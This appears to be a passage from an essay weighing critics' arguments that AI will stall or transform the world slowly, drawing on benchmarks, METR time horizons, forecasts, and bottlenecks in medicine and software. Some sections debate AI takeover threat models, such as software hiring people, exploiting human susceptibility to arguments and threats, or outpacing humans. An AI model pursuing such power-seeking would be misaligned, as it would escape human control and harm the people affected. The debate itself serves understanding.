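The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn statistical patterns and cannot reliably apply an abstract rule to new cases. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the network learned to end every answer with 0 and got the odd numbers wrong. A child who understood the rule "copy what you see" would have copied them correctly. Marcus expects large networks to make similar errors whenever a problem differs enough from their training examples. He wants engineers to combine networks with symbolic programs that apply rules explicitly.

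He found such errors in OpenAI's early models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wrong answers to questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander recalls that in 2022 he expected larger models to overcome these failures, while Pinker guessed that they would not. A year later, GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker observed that models at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

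Marcus could reply that the puzzles were only symptoms. Once he publishes a puzzle, it can enter the next model's training data, so a correct answer proves little. Newly written problems are a better test. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Unlikely things do happen, but the result is evidence in favour of anyone who had said 50 per cent, since they would have given it about 22 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

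That same month the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the test saturated.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, had no known proof that a model could have memorised. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models. Aaronson (2026) explained in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof covers a more general version of the hypothesis and consists of 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The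 communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), remarked that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks many people have misread it. Alpöge guided the models for months, and Marcus doubts that they could have succeeded alone. The proof would fill about 250,000 pages and, as far as he knows, introduces no new technique. It also relies on Lean's library, over two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years writing, and medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, which had few uses outside the game.

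The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also translates, writes software and answers medical questions. Marcus can fairly claim some credit for the method, since he recommends hybrids like this one, in which a network works with a symbolic checker. But Lean only rejects faulty steps, so Claude and Alpöge had to find the good ones, and Marcus had long doubted that a network could contribute much to that.

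His remaining claim is that such methods work far better where a computer can check the result. Yudkowsky largely agrees, but he is alarmed because he thinks improving AI is a task with checkable results. They disagree about how much of AI research a computer can check.

### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of an action. He thinks a system without one cannot plan or understand the physical world. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to build a different kind of system.

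One of his arguments is that a young child takes in far more data than a language model trains on. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, a total of roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. The largest language models at the time had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, around one-fiftieth as much. But most of what the eyes receive is repetitive, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a child learns from them. People blind from birth receive none of this data and still understand the world.

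His other argument concerns errors. A language model produces an answer one word at a time. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer permanently off course, then an answer of n words is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

At e = 0.01, a 100-word answer is right 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-word answer almost never. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but newer models often go back and correct their errors. Even without recovery, the formula would not imply a fixed limit on answer length. P falls to one half at a length of about 0.69/e, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can write answers ten times as long with the same chance of being right.

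In a January 2022 interview, LeCun also predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, because everyone knows this but no text explains it. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly in 2023, so text evidently contains more information about the physical world than he thought. But success at written puzzles does not show that text contains enough information to run a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

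### Chollet's test of learning efficiency

François Chollet distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire one. In his account, a language model stores a vast number of routines from its training data and retrieves the ones that fit a prompt. More data adds routines, but he argues that scaling does not teach a model to construct a new one from very few examples, as a person must when facing a new kind of problem.

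In 2019 he published a test of this ability, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger and better model, scored only about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering, and Chollet accepted that this was a real advance in adapting to new tasks. He had been right that scaling the older kind of model would not solve his puzzles, but a change of method solved most of them within months.

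AI systems largely solved the second version of the test in less than two years. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the test's annual contest rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The system sees a 64 × 64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people take when they first play the game. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as people do.

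| Date (2026) | Best result on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| March | 0.51% |
| July | 7.78% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| September | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, with a special test setup) |

Some of the early failures came from how the testers ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes them to a setup in which the model lost its earlier reasoning as it played. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compress it when it grew too long.

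Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Their best score on the public games was 99 per cent. One fair objection is that people supplied the scientific method and the model only followed it. This applies less to the 62.7 per cent that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports, because the standard setup only lets a model carry forward notes that it selects.

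These scores are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar task quickly. They do not measure how much experience a model needed before playing the game, which is still far more than any person gets.

### The frozen-skills argument

The most confident prediction of a stall depends on that difference. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. The argument starts from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. A professional who played for two-thirds of every day until age 35, an absurdly high estimate, would have played for only 23 years. People therefore learn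 the game more than 2,500 times faster. They also keep learning, and some top players believe they worked out how to beat AlphaStar after playing it repeatedly.

The post gives five reasons why scaling cannot make up for this inefficiency:

1. It would take too much energy. Using a calculation by Toby Ord, the post estimates that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the world's annual electricity generation and a million new data centres, for a modest gain.
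2. Models cannot learn from video as they learn from text, and researchers do not know how to change this.
3. For many skills there is hardly any data. Privacy rules mean that almost no recordings of psychotherapy exist, for example.
4. Most work keeps changing, so a system with fixed skills will fail when the world departs from its training data.
5. Models barely generalise. The post asks why, in trillions of words of output, there was not one correct and novel idea in any academic field.

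The fifth reason was already doubtful, because DeepMind had announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its language models, had found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices in fewer steps than any known method. After the Riemann proof, it is plainly false. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the fourth reason, at least for games that take hours rather than jobs that take years. The shortage of data for skills like psychotherapy remains a serious difficulty.

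Ord assumes in his calculation that training stays as inefficient as it was. More efficient training or extra reasoning at the time of use would reduce the cost. AlphaStar is also weak evidence about how language models learn, because it began with only recordings of human games. A language model brings a large stock of knowledge to each new task, which can help it learn faster, just as someone who already plays ten strategy games learns the eleventh quickly.

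Even if all five reasons were sound, they would not support a probability below 1 in 1,000. The post concedes that new ideas within deep learning could overcome the generalisation problem, and says of learning from video, "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone this uncertain about timing cannot be 99.9 per cent sure that the obstacles will remain in seven years.

### METR's time horizons

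Single tests fall one after another, so METR built a measure that covers many tasks of different lengths. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, has AI agents attempt it and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, in *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdo (2025) quoted METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, so the model would succeed at roughly one in eight tasks ten times as long as its horizon. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have checkable answers, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a person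 does in two hours.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and about five hours by January 2026, when Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR measured a new model at about 12 hours, and she decided her forecast had been much too cautious. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a higher figure of about a work week. If the horizon kept doubling at that rate, it would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028 from either starting point.

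The exact figures are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had to guess how much time some of them would take a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used better experts for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

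The trend may also exaggerate early progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for a single smooth exponential since 2019. But leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and the fastest growth came after that, in the range where Fithian found that human time tracks AI difficulty fairly closely. If deep learning had been about to stall in 2022, as some predicted, the curve should have flattened by now, but it has become steeper.

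### Unreliable answers and uncheckable work

Critics still have good evidence on reliability. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google, is a test of 544 questions that are easy for people. The team started from questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes the exam harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text.

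Random slips would be enough to explain the fall to 86 per cent. A model that slips on 3 per cent of tries would get five in a row right 86 per cent of the time, because 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. Such slips matter a lot to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and they support Marcus's complaint that AI is not trustworthy enough for many uses. The errors in vision fit LeCun's argument better. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard it has not arrived, although such tasks are getting harder to find.

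AI agents do less well on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) noted that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running finished models).

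In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate the length of task an agent can complete 80 per cent of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, and he found that the gap had widened since June.

His critics answer that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15 per cent were, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. OpenAI's agents also complete two-to-four-hour tasks almost half the time, and the gap between that length and 16 minutes suggests that length is not the main problem. The agents fail too often at short tasks, and their success rate then declines fairly slowly as tasks get longer. Even so, Naam has good reason to distrust forecasts that treat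 a benchmark horizon as a measure of what an agent can do in an office.

The critics' strongest evidence still comes from open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models probably struggle with such tasks because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody can quickly compute one for a good research direction. The reviewers who rejected the agents' papers in the CRUX trials found weaknesses in the same kind of work. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

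Models are improving at these tasks too. Within a year, the best designs in METR's exercise went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, and Faisal quotes METR researcher Matt Putz on how hard they are to quantify. Judgement has no trend line comparable to the one for software, so nobody can say whether the gap will take two years or twenty to close.

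### Forecasts that came too early

Believers in AI have a long record of the opposite error, predicting advances too early. In 1958 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

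Simon was confident because his and Newell's program, Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. He assumed that a machine that could do something so hard for people would soon do the other things people can do, but recognising a face and understanding a story turned out to be much harder to program than logic. Anyone who infers general superintelligence from the Riemann proof risks the same mistake. The inference is safer today because the same model that does the mathematics also understands the story, but it still assumes that success at work a computer can check will carry over to work a computer cannot check.

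More recent forecasts have also failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. In 2020 Elon Musk expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. Early progress was also slower than the "AI 2027" scenario projected. Commenters on tdo's post pointed out in 2025 that the scenario implied an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, and that scores on a leading coding test were ten percentage points behind schedule.

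By November 2026 the scenario had become too slow in one respect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their own model. Williams adds that their co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

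Critics have usually been wrong about particular tasks, which AI managed within a few years of their saying it could not. Believers have more often been wrong in expecting AI to do the whole range of human work sooner than it has. Superintelligence is a claim about that whole range, so AI's success at particular tasks, such as olympiad problems, is only weak evidence that superintelligence is coming. It is stronger evidence against the critics' theories of how language models work.

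### What forecasters expect

Surveys and forecasts seem to contradict one another, partly because their questions differ. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers for a March 2025 report, which Salvaggio describes in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project revised their dates in November 2026, as did the forecasting group Sentinel, Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

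| Forecasters | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI survey | Report of March 2025 | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April and May 2026 | When will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century? | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 |
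| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | When will AI be able to replace the best human AI researchers, without a deliberate slowdown? | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Will AI beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028? | 35–65% |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | When will superhuman AI arrive? | About 2028, previously 2031 |

Salvaggio's title overstates what the survey found. The surveyed researchers assessed one route to AGI, and someone who doubts that route can still expect AGI soon by another. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, but this is a view about priorities and doesn't show when they expect AGI.

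The Forecasting Research Institute's question sets a high bar, because a single occupation in which people keep an advantage would delay the date. Its panel also answered before the Riemann proof and METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project had the newest evidence but also a strong prior commitment to short timelines. It named the METR report as the biggest reason for the change, so its forecast depends heavily on a document from which Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. Lifland and colleagues checked the date with several simple extrapolations, which gave results from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but most of these start from the same recent acceleration and so provide weaker support than the same number of independent methods would.

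### If the method does stall

An argument that language models will stall becomes an argument against superintelligence only if no other method succeeds in time. Let p be the probability that current methods are enough to reach superintelligence by some date, and q the probability that, if they are not, a new method will reach it by then. The total probability is

p + (1 − p) · q

Someone who gives current methods a 10 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence, and a replacement a 20 per cent chance if they fail, should put the total at 28 per cent. A critic arguing for a low total therefore also has to show that a replacement is unlikely to succeed, but the arguments from reasoning, world models and learning efficiency are all about current methods.

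LeCun, Marcus and Chollet do not claim that q is low in the long run. LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain eventually, but he thinks language models cannot do this, so he is trying to build a system that can. Marcus recommends hybrids of networks and symbolic programs. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop AI that learns as efficiently as people do. The success of o3 on Chollet's first test shows how quickly a new technique can revive progress. It also shows how hard it is to say where the old method ends, since some people call o3 a new method because it learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and others call it another language model.

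A stall would also change how fast the next method arrives. Thousands of researchers are now looking for alternatives, with AI systems to help them and far more computing power than their predecessors had. But much of the funding comes from investors who expect current methods to keep improving, and the frozen-skills post predicts that the valuations of AI companies will crash when those methods stall. Disappointment has slowed the field before. Governments cut funding in the 1970s after early promises failed, and again around 1990, when rule-based systems proved expensive to maintain. Neural networks already existed by then, but they did not become the dominant method until more than twenty years later.

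## Arguments that superior intelligence would change the world slowly

Premise 5 is that a superintelligence would change the world greatly. A critic can doubt this while accepting that AI may keep improving until it surpasses people at nearly everything. Its effects could still arrive slowly, because other people, institutions and the physical world limit how fast anyone can put good ideas into practice.

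### Clever agents that fail to get their way

Power is the ability to change one's surroundings. Intelligence helps an agent to gain power, but a prisoner can be cleverer than all his guards and still be unable to open the door. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave funnier examples in a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence* (2016), on his website Idle Words. He accepted that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, but doubted that more of it would bring control:

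- Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat, but he could not predict a cat's behaviour especially well, and his paralysis made it hard for him to control one.
- Albert Einstein could not have reasoned an unwilling cat into a carrier. He would have had to use force.
- In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to wipe out emus that were damaging farms. The birds, as Global Nerdy quotes him, "avoided pitched battles, dispersed, and melted into the landscape", and won.
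- The smartest person Cegłowski ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.
- A genius alone on a desert island achieves little, because a civilisation's power comes from pooling many people's knowledge.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers each example. It argues that people are much easier to influence than cats, because they respond to arguments, wages and threats. Software with an internet connection can trade shares, send emails and hire staff, so it could pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. This answers the point about bodies well, but the software would still depend on people who can refuse the job or cut the connection.

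MIRI replies to the emu example that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Australia's later bounty scheme likewise killed far more emus than the soldiers had. But people have been fighting rats for thousands of years and every large city still has them, so the rat example is better evidence that the more intelligent side wins eventually than that it wins quickly.

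The roommate lacked ambition rather than power, and companies have little reason to build an AI that only wants to play games. The desert island is the weakest analogy. It fails because developers can run thousands of copies of an AI system that share what they learn, and Chollet's picture of an isolated artificial brain fails for the same reason.

### Methods, applications and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor turned the distinction between intelligence and power into a forecast in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They mean that AI will spread as those technologies did, with people in control and with economic effects that take decades. They divide the process into stages:

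| Stage | What happens | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model | Computing power, cost and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | Costly errors, unwritten knowledge and limits on sharing private data |
| Adoption | A person or organisation decides to use a product | The time it takes to change habits and learn the risks |
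| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Retraining, new rules and the reorganisation of work |

The length of the second stage can vary greatly. DeepMind's AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand their trials only gradually. The process took more than two decades.

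Electricity is their example of slow diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity added little to measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they had rearranged their buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and given them more autonomy.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come mainly from use. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. It does assume that the later stages would stay slow even with better methods, but an AI that can write the product, train the staff and redesign the factory might speed those up too.

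### The sepsis tool

Their example of caution in high-stakes work comes from hospitals. Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, offered hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that patients are more likely to survive if treated early. The program looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a possible reason. The program did no better than a coin toss on data from before patients had received tests or treatment, so its predictions may have depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

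The tool is an odd example of slow adoption because hospitals adopted it quickly, even though it worked badly. Only the benefit came slowly. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, 170 hospitals and care providers had started using the tool since 2017, and it did not need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator.

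Two San Diego emergency departments began using a better tool, COMPOSER, in December 2022. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports that the death rate among sepsis patients then fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about 60 fewer deaths a year. The researchers compared more than 6,000 admissions before and after the launch without assigning patients at random, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall.

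### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the word "superintelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and they think there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

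Comparing AI with people who use AI makes it almost impossible for AI to do better, because those people can always copy its answer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If most work became like chess, people with AI would still match AI, but only by doing what it recommended.

They predict that few real tasks will turn out this way, and name two that won't: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect AI to have no meaningful advantage at either task over trained people, particularly teams using simple software. They argue that chance makes some error unavoidable in such tasks, and that people are already close to the minimum.

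Scott Alexander and his colleagues dispute this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They agree that some error is unavoidable but see no reason why the limit on accuracy should fall at the human level. Human forecasting has improved since the 1980s, first when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually good forecasters and later through better ways of combining forecasts. At any point, an observer could have mistaken the best record so far for the limit. They concede that forecasting may be close to its limit, which would make it a favorable example for the opposing argument but a poor guide to engineering or medicine.

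### What changed in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Their central claim is the same as in 2025: human and organisational change will set the pace more than AI's capabilities will. Calling AI "transformative" is not a concession either, because the earlier essay already did so. The changes are elsewhere:

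| Subject | April 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Perhaps possible, but a gradual increase in automation is more likely | How to measure progress towards it is the first question on the research agenda |
| Bottlenecks | Mainly reasons to expect slow change | The "starting point" for working out how to speed things up |
| Institutions | Keeping control of AI needs no drastic policies | Adapting to AI needs "dramatic institutional change" |
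| Time scale | Decades | The four theses that define their position give none |

They still doubt most forecasts of self-improvement, and cite the CRUX trials as evidence that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research. But they now want early warning of progress in methods, although in 2025 they thought its speed had no direct bearing on AI's effects.

The new attitude to bottlenecks matters more for the forecast, because a prediction that institutions will slow AI down depends on nobody reforming them, and Kapoor and colleagues now recommend reform. If governments followed their advice, AI would change society faster than the 2025 essay suggested.

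### Why superintelligence is not omniscience

Some limits would remain whatever governments did. In his 2026 newsletter essay *2023*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects machines more intelligent than people within about ten years but doubts that they could take over the world. He defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, but knowledge depends on which data one has. Ball says Aristotle was more intelligent than he is but would do worse in a modern biology exam.

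Ball argues that two things keep even a superintelligence from knowing everything. One is computational irreducibility, an idea he takes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Wolfram writes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains* that for many systems, the only general way to find out what will happen is to run the system's rules step by step. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without simulating every day in between, but an irreducible process allows no such shortcut. Ball imagines a dry, mountainous planet that is about to get rain. He believes no intelligence could work out exactly where its rivers and lakes will lie in 50 years any faster than nature produces them.

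*The Power of Intelligence* makes a related argument about chaotic systems such as the weather, where quantum physics guarantees small errors that soon grow large enough to make a forecast useless. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

However, people who want to change the world can often avoid such predictions. A settler on Ball's planet who needs water can dig a canal instead of guessing where a river will form. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests asking an AI for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

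Ball's other limit is dispersed knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because the facts they need exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" (quoted by Drago) held by separate people. Ball applies this to the chipmaker TSMC, arguing that a superintelligence that had read the entire internet could not deduce what the company knows. Much of that knowledge is secret, and some of it has never been written down because no single employee knows how the whole process works.

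AI may weaken this limit as it spreads. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI could record local knowledge that used to be unwritten and combine more of it than people can. But a system can record what happens inside a factory only if the owner allows it, so AI would acquire this knowledge no faster than companies adopted it.

*What if superintelligence is just weak* replies to Ball that an AI only has to be better than people to defeat them, not omniscient. A commenter on the same post adds that Ball's reasoning would also prove that people could never cause human extinction. This is a fair criticism of his conclusion about takeovers, since people face the same two limits and still built nuclear weapons within a few years of starting. His claim about pace is stronger because, as Kelly argued, an AI would have to wait for the results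 of experiments however intelligent it was. Ball wants automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments at once, which would speed up research when the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

### How much time AI could save in developing a drug

Drug development shows how long such waits can be. According to a report by ASPE, the US health department's planning and evaluation office, the non-clinical phase takes 31 months on average and the clinical phase, in which researchers test the drug on people, takes about 95. Together they take ten and a half years.

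AI can help most in the non-clinical phase, by proposing molecules, predicting which will bind to a target and discarding those likely to be poisonous. Researchers still have to make the molecule and test it in animals. In the clinical phase, AI can help to design trials, find suitable patients, analyse results and prepare documents for the regulator. But researchers still have to wait five years to measure a five-year survival rate, and they cannot observe a side effect before it develops.

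Suppose, generously, that AI cut the whole non-clinical phase to nothing:

| Assumption | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Present averages | 126 months | None |
| Non-clinical phase takes no time | 95 months | 25% |
| Clinical phase takes half as long | 78.5 months | 38% |
| Both | 47.5 months | 62% |

If drug discovery were instant, developing a new drug would still take almost eight years, about a quarter less than the average. Halving the clinical phase would save more time. These averages leave out the basic research done before there is a molecule to test, which AI could also shorten.

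Speeding up one step of a process may not shorten the whole process at all. Medical Xpress' *New drug development still takes 8 years despite faster FDA review* (2009) reports that the FDA had cut its average approval time to 1.1 years by 2005–07, but that trials and approval together still took about eight years because trials had grown longer.

Clinical trials can go much faster when governments push for speed. Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* puts the usual time from first human trial to approval at about eight years for drugs against infections, and the final stage of vaccine trials alone at around three years. In 2020 the first Covid-19 vaccines went from first human trial to emergency authorisation in less than a year. Governments paid companies to overlap steps that normally follow one another, and the virus was so common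 that differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people showed up quickly. Trials for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's could not go as fast.

AI could also increase the number of successful drugs without making any of them arrive sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines. Patients would benefit greatly, but only after the first of the better-chosen drugs had spent years in trials.

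### More code, but few more releases

Bottlenecks should be weaker in software than almost anywhere else, because software needs no clinical trials and programmers adopted AI early. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests.

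The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the officer announced the goal. It rose by about 12 per cent when each developer started using AI, and kept rising as they gained experience. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer's load doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the code than human review. He and his colleagues warn that merged pull requests are only a proxy for productivity, and that the exact size of the effect is uncertain without random assignment.

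Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work through to its release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone produced these multiples of their previous output:

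| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

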